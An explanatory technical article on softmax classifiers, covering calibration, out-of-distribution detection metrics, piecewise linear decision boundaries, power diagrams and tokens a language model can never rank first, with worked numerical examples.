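# Softmax classifiers: piecewise linear decision boundaries and overconfident predictions

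## What a softmax classifier computes and how its confidence is judged

A softmax classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes by giving each class a probability. Its final step, the softmax function, takes one arbitrary number per class and turns these into positive numbers that add to 1. Most neural networks that label images or sort documents end with this step, and language models use it to pick the next piece of text from a vocabulary. The class with the largest probability is the prediction. People commonly read this top probability, which many papers call the maximum softmax probability (MSP), as the network's confidence.

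How far the top probability can be read as confidence matters in practice. A hospital may want to send doubtful scans to a radiologist, and the simplest way to pick them out is to set a threshold on the top probability. But the calculation doesn't compare the input with the training data, so the top probability can be high even for an input unlike anything the network was trained on.

### From input to probabilities

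A network that classifies images as cats, dogs or horses receives each image as a long list of pixel values, x. The hidden layers transform this list step by step, and the last one outputs a shorter list of numbers, the feature vector z. The space of all such vectors is the final hidden space. It has hundreds or thousands of dimensions in a real image network, but this example uses two.

One linear layer remains. It holds a weight vector w_k and a bias b_k for each class k, and from them it computes a score for the class, the logit:

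ℓ_k = w_k·z + b_k

Each logit is a linear function of z, which is why the boundaries between classes in this space turn out to be pieces of flat surfaces. The softmax then exponentiates the K logits and divides by their sum:

p_k = exp(ℓ_k) / (exp(ℓ_1) + … + exp(ℓ_K))

Suppose the image produces z = (2, 1). With some made-up weights, the pass looks like this:

| Class | Weights | Bias | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
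|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0.5) | 0 | 2.5 | 12.18 | 0.705 |
| Dog | (0.5, 1) | −0.5 | 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.260 |
| Horse | (−1, 0.5) | 1 | −0.5 | 0.61 | 0.035 |

The prediction is "cat", with a top probability of 0.705. The logit margin, the gap between the largest and second-largest logits, is 1, so the cat probability is e¹ ≈ 2.7 times the dog probability. With a margin of 5, it would be about 148 times the dog probability. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) give this fast growth of the exponential as a reason softmax outputs are so often near 1, since small additions to the logits can change the probabilities a great deal.

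Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Subtracting 10 from all three logits in the table shrinks every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division, so the cat still gets 0.705. An alternative design gives each class its own yes-or-no output through a sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−ℓ)). With that design, the lowered cat logit of −7.5 would give a probability of about 0.0006, and the network could in effect reject all three classes at once, which a softmax cannot do. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison of detection methods on images of plant disease, describes the softmax as a zero-sum competition, in which high confidence in one class necessarily lowers confidence in the others.

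Training adjusts the weights of all the layers to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class, averaged over the N training examples:

L = −(1/N) · Σ_i log p_{y_i}(x_i)

The image above contributes 0.35 to the sum if it really is a cat and 3.35 if it is a horse. We can reasonably expect this procedure to produce meaningful probabilities. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) cites the standard result that the expected loss is lowest exactly when the network's probabilities equal the true ones. If 70% of the images that look like this one are cats, the best output for "cat" is 0.7. But this expectation covers only images from the same source as the training data, so the loss gives the network no target for images from anywhere else.

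### Which class, given that it is one of them

The K probabilities add to 1 whatever the input is. They answer a conditional question: if this input belongs to one of the K classes, which one? Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, make the missing part explicit by considering a network with an additional class for everything else. For each of the ordinary classes, the full probability then splits into two factors:

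p(class k | x) = p(class k | x, x belongs) × p(x belongs | x)

An ordinary softmax classifier estimates only the first factor. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cat–dog classifier that receives a photograph of an airplane. If the airplane has some feature that separates cats from dogs, the output may be 0.99 for "cat". If the second factor were 0.01, the full probability of "cat" would be about 0.01, but the classifier has no output for the second factor.

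Two kinds of doubt are easy to run together here. Label uncertainty is doubt about which of the known classes is right. Unfamiliarity concerns whether the input belongs to any of them. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, illustrate the contrast with a network for handwritten digits. A scrawl halfway between a 1 and a 7 is a perfectly ordinary input with an uncertain label, and a softmax can express that by splitting its probability between the two digits. A picture of a piece of clothing is a different matter, since no digit is right. The nearest thing to a refusal is an even spread over all ten digits, but a hopelessly smudged digit would deserve the same output. (Much of the literature uses the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" uncertainty in this connection. Epistemic uncertainty is, strictly, doubt about the model or its parameters,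 and Li and colleagues argue that it too is something other than unfamiliarity.)

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that comes from a different source than the training data. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, imagine a classifier that separates apes from bears. It might be given an ape of a breed absent from its training set, a meerkat, or a photograph of a house number. The unfamiliar ape still belongs to one of the classes, and researchers call this covariate shift because only the appearance of a known class has changed. The meerkat and the house number belong to neither class, which is called semantic shift. Work on OOD detection usually concerns semantic shift. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on combining several classifiers for detection, states the convention that covariate-shifted inputs count as in-distribution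 because the classifier should handle them. Jaeger and colleagues are less comfortable with this labeling, since how much an image may vary before it becomes an outlier is partly subjective.

Adversarial inputs are also unfamiliar, but they start as ordinary inputs that someone changes slightly and deliberately to make the classifier get them wrong. The change is often too small for a person to notice. An altered image of a cat still shows a cat, so a correct answer exists. These inputs are a problem for any confidence score because the attacker manipulates the outputs used to compute it. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) classes them as a setting in which confidence is "deliberately misled".

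### Three jobs for one number

People use the top probability for at least three purposes, and success at one does not imply success at another.

Taken most literally, a classifier's confidence is its chance of being right. A classifier is calibrated if its top probabilities match the share of its predictions that are correct. In an example from Guo and colleagues, 80 of 100 predictions with a top probability of 0.8 should be right. Formally, P(prediction is correct | top probability = p) = p for every p. This probability is again defined over data from one particular source, so calibration on familiar images does not guarantee calibration on others.

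Error detection only requires the score to be higher for right predictions than for wrong ones, whatever the actual values, so that a threshold can separate them. A selective classifier predicts when the score is above the threshold and abstains when it is below. The last task is to flag inputs that are OOD or adversarial. Hendrycks and Gimpel presented error detection and OOD detection as a pair of tasks and proposed the top probability as the baseline for both.

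This example uses three hypothetical scores for a ten-class network. The network classifies ten familiar images, eight correctly and two incorrectly, and then receives two unfamiliar images.

| | Right (8) | Wrong (2) | Unfamiliar (2) | Job it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Calibration |
| Score B | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.995 | Error detection |
| Score C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | OOD detection |

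Score A is perfectly calibrated on the familiar images, since 80% of the predictions are right, but it is useless for deciding which ones to check. Score B overstates the chance of being right by nearly 20 percentage points, yet a threshold of 0.98 catches both errors, though it misses both unfamiliar images. Score C is useful only for flagging the unfamiliar images.

Jaeger and colleagues point out that calibration and ranking are independent requirements. They add that someone who only wants to filter out the least certain 20% of cases can set the cut-off on a validation set and does not need calibrated values. Calibration matters when someone, such as a doctor, reads the confidence value itself. A score that gave 1 to every right prediction and 0 to every wrong one would meet both requirements perfectly, but the top probability cannot do this because, with K classes, it is never below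 1/K.

Temperature scaling, the usual fix for poor calibration, changes a classifier's confidence without changing its predicted class. It divides all the logits by one positive number T before the softmax. With T = 2, the probability of "cat" in the first table drops from 0.705 to 0.547, but "cat" remains the prediction. With two classes, the top probability depends only on the logit margin, so changing the temperature changes the confidence values but not their order. With more classes, the order is mostly preserved but can change. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives a four-class example in which image A has probabilities 0.45, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05, while image B has 0.40 for one class and 0.20 for each of the other three. A ranks above B, but at a temperature of 0.3 their top probabilities become 0.59 and 0.77, so B ranks above A. A's top probability rises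 less because its second class is almost as likely as its first.

According to Rabanser and Papernot (2025) in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, recalibration can change how predictions rank by confidence, but this effect is inherently limited. A recalibration that applies one increasing function directly to the top probabilities cannot change the ranking at all. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for language models that moderate content, therefore advises evaluating calibration and error ranking separately.

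### Measuring how well a score separates

For the two detection jobs, plain accuracy is a poor yardstick. If 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, a detector that never flags anything is 99% accurate. Researchers mostly report two other numbers, and ten scores are enough to work both out:

- Familiar images: 0.99, 0.97, 0.93, 0.88, 0.62
- Unfamiliar images: 0.95, 0.81, 0.70, 0.55, 0.41

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one, with ties counting as half. The five familiar and five unfamiliar images here form 25 pairs. The familiar images at 0.99 and 0.97 score higher than all five unfamiliar ones, those at 0.93 and 0.88 score higher than four each, and the one at 0.62 scores higher than two. The familiar image therefore scores higher in 20 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.80.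 Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Many papers report the AUROC multiplied by 100.

FPR@95 is the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) defines it in the usual way, as the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Lower is better. Accepting four of the five familiar images would reach only 80%, so the threshold has to drop to 0.62 to accept them all. It then also accepts three of the five unfamiliar images (0.95, 0.81 and 0.70), for an FPR@95 of 60%. That is a bad result, although the same ten scores give a respectable AUROC. FPR@95 depends heavily on the least confident familiar inputs. If the 0.62 were 0.45, the AUROC would fall slightly to 0.76, but the FPR@95 would rise to 80%.

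Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that both measures depend only on the order of the scores. Squaring all ten scores would not change either measure, so they cannot be used to detect poor calibration. They also do not depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose a detector with an FPR@95 of 60% receives 1,000 familiar images and 10 unfamiliar ones. It flags 50 of the familiar images and 4 of the unfamiliar ones, so more than nine in ten of the images it flags are familiar.

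Error detection also uses AUROC, but it compares correct predictions with wrong ones instead of familiar inputs with unfamiliar ones. A change that improves OOD detection can therefore worsen error detection. Suppose the network misclassified the familiar image at 0.62 and got the other four right. The error-detection AUROC is then 1, because the one mistake ranks below every correct prediction. If the score of that mistake rises to 0.90, the error-detection AUROC falls to 0.75, while the OOD AUROC improves to 0.88 and the FPR@95 to 20%. Jaeger and colleagues object that the standard OOD test rewards high confidence on misclassified familiar inputs, and they propose leaving those inputs out when the test concerns new classes.

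## Why decision boundaries are piecewise linear in the final hidden space

A decision boundary is the set of points where a classifier switches from one predicted class to another. In the final hidden space, a softmax classifier's decision boundary is made of flat pieces because every logit is a linear function of the feature vector z.

Class i beats class j at a point z when ℓ_i is larger than ℓ_j. Written out, the condition is:

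(w_i − w_j)·z + (b_i − b_j) > 0

The points where the left side equals zero form a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it, such as a line in two dimensions or a plane in three. It is perpendicular to w_i − w_j. The biases shift it but do not tilt it. In the example with cats, dogs and horses, the two features are z = (u, v). "Cat" scores higher than "dog" where 0.5u − 0.5v + 0.5 is positive, which is everywhere below the line v = u + 1. The example image, at (2, 1), is below that line.

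The network predicts "cat" where the "cat" logit is larger than every other logit. The "cat" region is therefore the intersection of K − 1 half-spaces, one for each other class, which makes it a convex polyhedron. "Convex" means that the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. Suppose the "cat" logit exceeds the "dog" logit by 1 at one point and by 3 at another. Logits change at a constant rate along a straight line, so the difference is 2 at the halfway point and positive all the way between the two points. The same holds for every other class, so the network also labels the average of two "cat" feature vectors "cat".

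The whole boundary is the set of points where two or more classes tie for the largest logit. Each pair of classes contributes at most one flat piece, so the boundary has at most three pieces for three classes and at most 499,500 for 1,000 classes.

The softmax does not move these pieces, because the exponential function preserves the order of the logits and every class is divided by the same sum. The ratio of two probabilities is p_i/p_j = exp(ℓ_i − ℓ_j), which equals 1 exactly where the two logits are equal. Temperature scaling does not move the pieces either, because it only changes the exponent to (ℓ_i − ℓ_j)/T, which is zero at the same points.

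### Three classes in a plane

Consider a classifier with two features, no biases and these weight vectors:

w_1 = (2, 0), w_2 = (−1, √3), w_3 = (−1, −√3)

The three weight vectors have length 2 and point 120° apart, an arrangement that trained networks often approximate. The logits are 2u, −u + √3v and −u − √3v. Setting them equal in pairs gives three lines through the origin, but only half of each line is a decision boundary.

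Classes 1 and 2, for example, tie along the line v = √3u. At the point (1, √3) on this line, both have a logit of 2 and class 3 has −4, so the prediction changes across the line there. At the opposite point, (−1, −√3), classes 1 and 2 both have −2 but class 3 has 4, so the prediction is class 3 on both sides of the line. The part of the line that is a decision boundary ends at the origin, where all three logits are zero.

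| Tied classes | Line | Half that is a real boundary | Winner on the other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | v = √3u | Ray at 60° | Class 3 |
| 1 and 3 | v = −√3u | Ray at 300° | Class 2 |
| 2 and 3 | v = 0 | Ray at 180° | Class 1 |

The three rays divide the plane into three wedges of 120°, each centered on the weight vector of its class.

In *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning*, Yousefzadeh (2023) states that a point is on the boundary between two classes when their scores tie and no other class scores higher. Some pairs of classes have no such point, so their regions never touch. Yousefzadeh gives the hypothetical example of a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, which might have a boundary between two types of fish but none between planes and alligators. A feature vector moving from "plane" to "alligator" would then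 have to cross the region of some other class.

### Regions that run to infinity and classes that never win

The wedges in the example all extend to infinity, but other regions can be bounded. Whether a region is bounded depends on the convex hull of the weight vectors, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. In two dimensions, the hull's outline is like a rubber band stretched around their tips.

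If w_i is a corner of the hull, then there is a unit vector d such that w_i·d > w_j·d for every other class j. Moving z a distance t along d raises class i's logit relative to class j's by t(w_i − w_j)·d. This increase grows without limit as t grows, so class i eventually has the largest logit whatever the biases are, and its region is unbounded.

If w_i is strictly inside the hull, some other weight vector reaches farther in every direction. Whichever way z moves, another class eventually overtakes class i. The region is then either bounded or empty. (A weight vector on the edge of the hull but not at a corner is an intermediate case, with a region that either runs to infinity or is empty.)

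Adding a fourth class to the example shows both outcomes. Class 4 has weight vector (0, 0), in the middle of the triangle formed by the other three weight vectors, so its logit equals its bias everywhere. With a bias of 1, class 4 is predicted wherever the other three logits are all below 1, which is a triangle with corners at (−1, 0), (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87). The three original boundary rays now start from these corners instead of the origin. The probability of class 4 has its maximum, e/(e + 3) ≈ 0.475, at the origin, whereas the probability of class 1 approaches 1 as z moves away from the origin in the direction of w_1.

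With a bias of 0, class 4 is never the single most probable class. The other three weight vectors add to zero, so their logits also add to zero at every point and cannot all be negative. Class 4 reaches its highest probability, 0.25, at the origin, where all four classes tie.

Without biases, a class whose weight vector lies inside the convex hull of the other classes' weight vectors can never have the largest logit on its own. Its weight vector is a weighted average of the others, so its logit is the same weighted average of their logits and cannot exceed the largest of them. Biases add a constant to the difference between the class's logit and that average, and a large enough constant gives the class a bounded region.

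Pearce and colleagues note that appending a 1 to the feature vector turns each class's bias into one more weight. The plane in the example then becomes the slice at height 1 of a three-dimensional space, in which every boundary passes through the origin and every region is a cone. The triangle is where this slice cuts the cone of class 4.

### Tokens that a language model can never rank first

In a language model, the classes are tokens, the words and pieces of words in its vocabulary, and they far outnumber the features. According to *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026), Qwen3.5-4B has 248,320 weight vectors in its output layer and a feature vector of length 2,560, or about 97 classes per dimension. If some of these weight vectors are inside the hull, the model may have tokens that it can never rank first for any input.

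Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020), in *Stolen Probability*, proved that a word inside the hull always has a lower probability than at least one word on the hull. They looked for such words in small models trained on Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. In AWD-LSTM, a recurrent network, their approximate detector flagged 6,155 words at 50 dimensions and 2,064 at 200. These counts are weak evidence of how common the problem is, because the researchers tuned the detector to flag at least 1,000 words. Their comparison of probabilities is more convincing. They recorded the highest probability each word received on the training text and averaged this over the top 500 words in a group. At 200 dimensions, the average was 0.113% for the flagged words and 43.3% for a random group of the same size.

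In *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) used an exact test. For each token, they checked whether any feature vector z satisfies all the inequalities needed to give that token the highest logit. This is a linear program, so a solver can prove that no such z exists. Because the solver is slow, they first tried a quick search, which starts with z equal to the token's own weight vector and, whenever another token has a higher logit, reflects z across the hyperplane between the two classes. For most tokens, the search soon finds such a z.

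They found no unwinnable tokens in seven language models, including BERT and GPT-2. They found some in 13 of 143 translation models, but only two of the 427 affected tokens were word stems, and most of the rest were single characters or noise. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) applied the same code to two more language models and found none.

This is largely because, in a space with many dimensions, nearly every point in a random set is a corner of the hull. With 10,000 classes and random weights, Grivas and colleagues expected no unwinnable classes beyond 30 dimensions. A shortage of dimensions still rules out some complete rankings of the classes. With four classes, two features and no biases, only 12 of the 24 possible rankings can occur. A classifier with at least K − 1 features can normally produce every ranking, so an image network with ten classes and 512 features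 does not have this limitation.

The newest measurements show that the problem can occur in current language models when training or compression leaves weight vectors too close together. Pappalardo (2026), in *Estimating Silenced Tokens in Quantized LLMs*, counted tokens that can never be the sole winner, both at full precision and after quantization, which rounds the weights to save memory. These are the counts for one common method of rounding to 8 bits:

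| Model | Unwinnable rows at full precision | Added by 8-bit rounding |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 264 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0 | 287 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Up to 1,401 | 834 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2,233 | 0 |

Of the 2,233 rows in Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2,212 are exact duplicates of other rows. Two classes with the same weights and no biases tie everywhere, so there is no hyperplane between them. Rounding creates more duplicates by moving nearby weight vectors onto the same grid point. This mostly affects short vectors that belong to tokens that were rare in training. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, 550 of the 834 newly affected rows were for Thai tokens.

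Rounding to 8 bits seems to do little practical damage. Across 32 million positions in Wikipedia text, none of the newly affected tokens was the correct next token for any of the three models Pappalardo checked. Rounding GPT-2 to 3 bits left it unable to rank some digits first, but its predictions had already collapsed at 4 bits. These results concern only the top choice. A program that samples from the probabilities can still output an unwinnable token, because the softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero.

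A related limit affects classifiers that give each label its own sigmoid, so that several labels can apply at once. Label k then has a single boundary, the hyperplane w_k·z + b_k = 0. Grivas, Vergari and Lopez (2023), in *Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck*, showed that when such a classifier has more labels than features, the number of label combinations it can never predict is exponential. They also designed an output layer that makes every combination of up to a chosen number of labels possible.

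### Decision regions as power diagrams

Distances give another way to describe the same regions. A Voronoi diagram divides space into regions, each containing the points closest to one of several fixed points, called sites. A map that shows the nearest post office for every address in a town is a Voronoi diagram. A power diagram, or weighted Voronoi diagram, compares squared distances after subtracting a fixed amount for each site, so increasing a site's amount enlarges its region.

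A softmax classifier's decision regions always form a power diagram. To see this, take w_k as the site for class k and subtract ‖w_k‖² + 2b_k from its squared distance to z:

‖z − w_k‖² − (‖w_k‖² + 2b_k) = ‖z‖² − 2ℓ_k

The term ‖z‖² is the same for every class, so the class with the smallest value has the largest logit. *The Geometry of Deep Networks* (Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues, 2019) gives this form. *Few-shot Learning as Cluster-induced Voronoi Diagrams* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2022) instead puts the site at w_k/2 and subtracts b_k + ‖w_k‖²/4. Both versions produce the same regions, so a site's location has no special meaning by itself.

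If the subtracted amount is the same for every class, the power diagram is an ordinary Voronoi diagram, as in the three-class example, where the amount is always 4. The fourth class has its site at the origin, and its subtracted amount is twice its bias. With a bias of 2, that amount is also 4, and the boundary with class 1 is halfway between the two sites, at u = 1. With a bias of 1, the boundary moves to u = 0.5. With a bias of 0, it reaches the origin, and the fourth class's region shrinks to a single point.

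In an ordinary Voronoi diagram, every site is in its own region, because no other site is closer to it than itself. *Voronoi diagrams and weighted complexes*, a textbook chapter, notes that a site in a power diagram can lie outside its region and that the region can even be empty. In the cat–dog–horse classifier, the site for "dog" lies outside its region. At that site, the weight vector (0.5, 1), the logits are 1 for "cat", 0.75 for "dog" and 1 for "horse", so the classifier doesn't predict "dog" there. The region isn't empty, because the classifier predicts "dog" at other points, such as (1, 3).

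The rule about corners has a counterpart for ordinary Voronoi diagrams. *Voronoi Diagrams* (Aurenhammer and Klein, 1996) proves that in the plane, a site's region is unbounded exactly when the site is on the convex hull.

The sites come from the weights and need not coincide with the averages of the training features, so these distances do not measure closeness to the training data. The classifier assigns a class to every feature vector, however far the vector is from the sites.

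Ma and colleagues tested whether the extra freedom of a power diagram helps when a classifier has very few training examples. They restricted the classifier to an ordinary Voronoi diagram by fixing each bias at −‖w_k‖²/4. With five classes and one training image per class, accuracy on mini-ImageNet was 65.58% with the restriction and 65.45% without it. The difference is well within the reported margins of about 0.44 points, so the restriction did not noticeably reduce accuracy.

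### Non-negative and fixed-length features

So far z could be anywhere in the hidden space, but many networks restrict it. Some apply a ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero, just before the last linear layer. The feature vectors then lie only in the part of the space where all coordinates are zero or positive. The boundaries there are still flat and the regions still convex, but some regions may lie entirely outside that part of the space.

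With non-negative features, a class may never win even if its weight vector is a corner of the hull. In the three-class example, only the quarter of the plane between 0° and 90° remains. Class 1 wins from 0° to 60° and class 2 from 60° to 90°. Class 3's weight vector is a corner of the hull, but class 3 never wins because w_1 is larger than w_3 in both coordinates. A network trained on all three classes would have to learn different weights.

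Other networks rescale every feature vector to the same length, so all of them lie on a sphere and no class's region can extend to infinity. The flat boundaries cut this sphere along circles. Without biases, these are great circles, and if the weight vectors also have equal length, the network predicts the class whose weight vector makes the smallest angle with z. Ma and colleagues call this arrangement a spherical Voronoi diagram.

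Without biases, fixing the length of the feature vectors does not affect which classes can win, because each region is a cone and contains vectors of every length. Biases can make the length matter, as with class 4, which has a bias of 1 and wins inside a triangle with corners at distance 1 from the origin. If all feature vectors have length 1, they touch the triangle only at those corners, where class 4 ties with two others. If they all have length 0.4, class 4 always wins.

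Even when their length isn't fixed, the features a real network produces have a limited range. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) assumes that a transformer's final vectors all lie inside a ball and divides the ball into regions according to the most likely next token. Grivas and colleagues limited each feature to values between −100 and 100 in their search, because a bounded region might exist only at feature values that the network cannot produce.

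### The same boundary in the input space

The boundary need not be flat in the input space, such as the space of an image's pixel values. There, it is the set of inputs x whose feature vectors lie on a boundary in the hidden space. Because the hidden layers do not preserve straight lines, a single flat piece in the hidden space can correspond to a bent or curved surface in the input space, or to several separate ones.

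A boundary that is linear in the hidden space can bend in the input space. Suppose a network has two inputs, x_1 and x_2, and a single feature, z = |x_1| + |x_2|, which four ReLU units can compute. The last layer predicts class A if z is below 1 and class B if it is above. The boundary is one point in the hidden space and a diamond in the input space, with corners at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Class B's region, everything outside the diamond, is not convex, because (2, 0) and (−2, 0) belong to class B but their midpoint belongs to class A. If the feature were |x_1| alone, the boundary would be two parallel lines, x_1 = 1 and x_1 = −1, with class B in two disconnected parts. If the feature were smooth, such as x_1² + x_2², the boundary would be a circle.

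The diamond is typical of ReLU networks, which are affine on each of many separate regions of the input space. Balestriero and colleagues show for two-class networks that the boundary is flat within each such region and can bend only where it passes into the next one. The pieces join up because the network's output is continuous. If the flat pieces on the two sides are perpendicular to the vectors α and α′, the angle θ between them satisfies:

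cos θ = |α·α′| / (‖α‖ ‖α′‖)

For two neighboring sides of the diamond, α = (1, 1) and α′ = (1, −1), so the cosine is 0 and the boundary turns by 90°.

Decision regions that are convex in the hidden space therefore need not be convex in the space of images. If a network labels two photographs "cat", the average of their feature vectors is also classified as "cat". But averaging the photographs pixel by pixel produces a double exposure, which the hidden layers may map to a different region.

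## What the top probability measures

The decision boundary determines which class the network predicts. The top probability depends on how far the winning logit is ahead of the others. If class i wins, dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(ℓ_i) gives:

p_i = 1 / (1 + Σ_{j≠i} exp(−(ℓ_i − ℓ_j)))

Each other class adds one term to the sum, and that term shrinks exponentially as the gap between the top logit and that class's logit grows. In the cat–dog–horse example, the "cat" logit exceeds the "dog" logit by 1 and the "horse" logit by 3. The two terms are 0.368 and 0.050, so the top probability is 1/(1 + 0.368 + 0.050) = 0.705.

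### Two classes

With two classes there is only one rival, and the top probability is a sigmoid of the logit margin. The margin is also a distance in disguise. Dividing (w_1 − w_2)·z + (b_1 − b_2) by the length of w_1 − w_2 gives d, the signed distance from z to the boundary, which is positive on class 1's side. Therefore:

p_1 = 1 / (1 + exp(−‖w_1 − w_2‖ · d))

The length of w_1 − w_2 controls how steeply the top probability rises with distance from the boundary. If the length is 2, a point at distance 1 gets a probability of 0.881 and a point at distance 2 gets 0.982. If the length is 4, the point at distance 1 gets 0.982. Doubling all the weights and biases doubles the length without moving the boundary.

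All points at the same signed distance from the decision boundary get the same probability, so the contours of equal confidence are hyperplanes parallel to it. A feature vector can move along one of these hyperplanes indefinitely, away from all the training data, without changing its probability.

A threshold on the top probability can miss unfamiliar inputs. Pearce and colleagues derived the region where an unfamiliar input's feature vector must fall for the classifier to be less confident about it than about, say, 95% of the training data. For two classes with opposite weight vectors, this region is a slab around the decision boundary, between two parallel hyperplanes. A score based on the density of the training features would flag everything outside the training clusters, including points on either side of the slab and points far along it.

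### Many classes

With more than two classes, the logit margin alone does not fix the top probability, because the other rivals also contribute to the sum. Call the margin γ. The runner-up contributes exp(−γ) and none of the other K − 2 rivals can contribute more than that, so:

1 / (1 + (K − 1)·exp(−γ)) ≤ top probability ≤ 1 / (1 + exp(−γ))

The top probability equals the lower bound when all the other classes tie for second place, and it approaches the upper bound when all of them except the runner-up are far behind. With 1,000 classes and a margin of 5, the top probability can be anywhere from 0.13 to just under 0.993. Conversely, a top probability of 0.9 from the same classifier can come with any margin from about 2.2 to 9.1.

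A different margin makes the relation exact. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, compare the winning logit with all its rivals at once:

m = ℓ_i − log Σ_{j≠i} exp(ℓ_j)

The top probability is then 1/(1 + exp(−m)) for any number of classes K. The combined margin m equals γ when there are two classes and is smaller than γ by at most log(K − 1) when there are more. For 1,000 classes, log(K − 1) is about 6.9.

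Distance to the boundary also bounds the top probability. Each gap ℓ_i − ℓ_j is the distance from z to the hyperplane between classes i and j, multiplied by ‖w_i − w_j‖. If z is at least δ away from every boundary of its region, then every gap is at least δ times the smallest distance between any two weight vectors. Yousefzadeh uses this to derive a lower bound, and uses the largest distance between weight vectors to derive an upper bound.

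Yousefzadeh gives figures for a vision transformer (ViT), an image network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches. It was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The distances between its weight vectors range from 0.876 to 0.969. A feature vector at least 3 away from every boundary must therefore have a top probability of at least 0.60, and one at least 5.02 away must have at least 0.90. Within 0.42 of a boundary, the top probability cannot exceed 0.60. For comparison, the convex hull of the training features has a diameter of 10.4, and the box he takes as the whole feature space has a diameter of 110. The bounds are the same inside and outside the hull, so he concludes that only closeness to a decision boundary can explain a low top probability.

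The nearest boundary can be with a class other than the runner-up. At z = (2, 0), the cat–dog–horse classifier has logits of 2, 0.5 and −1, so "dog" is second. But the boundary with "horse" is closer, at a distance of 1.5 compared with 2.12 for "dog". The weight vectors for "cat" and "horse" are farther apart than those for "cat" and "dog", so the cat–horse logit gap closes faster as z moves toward the boundary.

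### Moving outward from the origin

In the classifier with three weight vectors 120° apart, the ray z = (r, 0) runs through the middle of class 1's wedge. The logits along this ray are 2r, −r and −r. Both gaps are 3r, so the top probability is 1/(1 + 2·exp(−3r)), which approaches 1 far from the boundary.

| r | Logits | Top probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.4, −0.2, −0.2 | 0.48 |
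| 1 | 2, −1, −1 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 6, −3, −3 | 0.9998 |

Suppose the training features of class 1 form a tight cluster around (1, 0). A new point at r = 0.2 is 0.8 from the cluster's center and gets a top probability of 0.48. A point at r = 3 is 2 from the center and gets 0.9998. The top probability keeps rising as a point moves out past the cluster, so it doesn't measure resemblance to the training data, since resemblance peaks at the cluster and falls off on both sides.

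The top probability also depends on the ray's direction. Along the boundary between classes 1 and 2, those two classes stay tied while class 3 drops away, so the top probability approaches 0.5. A small angle away from the boundary is enough to change this. At 10°, the top probability is 0.63 at distance 1 and 0.998 at distance 10. *Enhancing Classifier Conservativeness and Robustness by Polynomiality* (2022) gives the general limit for linear logits, in which each class probability tends to 1 or 0 as the input goes to infinity, apart from ties. It proposes replacing the exponential with a polynomial function, and in its one-dimensional, two-class example the probability then returns to 1/2 at both ends.

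The points with a top probability below 0.9 form a band along the three boundary rays. Far from the origin, the band extends 0.63 to each side of a ray, because only two classes compete there. Near the origin, the third class still has some of the probability, and on the ray above, z has to be 0.83 away from the nearest boundary for the top probability to reach 0.9. Pearce and colleagues prove in general that contours of equal top probability are curved where boundaries meet and become flat farther out.

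When there are no biases, multiplying z by a positive number has the same effect as dividing the temperature by that number. Pearce and colleagues use this to separate two influences on confidence, the length of the feature vector and its direction. Lengthening the vector raises the top probability unless all the classes tie. This isn't always true when there are biases. For example, class 4 in the earlier example, which has a zero weight vector and a bias of 1, reaches its highest probability, 0.475, at the origin.

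These statements all concern the final hidden space. The hidden layers determine whether an actual image can produce such long feature vectors, though Pearce and colleagues cite a 2019 proof that scaling up an input can make a ReLU network arbitrarily confident.

### The class given the input, and the input itself

The formula for the top probability contains only z and the final layer's weights and biases. Training determines the weights and biases, but no term in the formula measures how near z is to the training features. Two training sets that produce the same final layer therefore give the same probability at z, even if one has thousands of examples around z and the other has none.

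Probability theory expresses this with two separate quantities. The density p(x) describes how common inputs like x are. The class probability p(k | x), also called the posterior, describes how the inputs found at x divide among the classes. Their product is the joint density:

p(x, k) = p(k | x) · p(x)

Any density can be combined with any set of class probabilities, so knowing p(k | x) everywhere does not narrow down p(x) at all.

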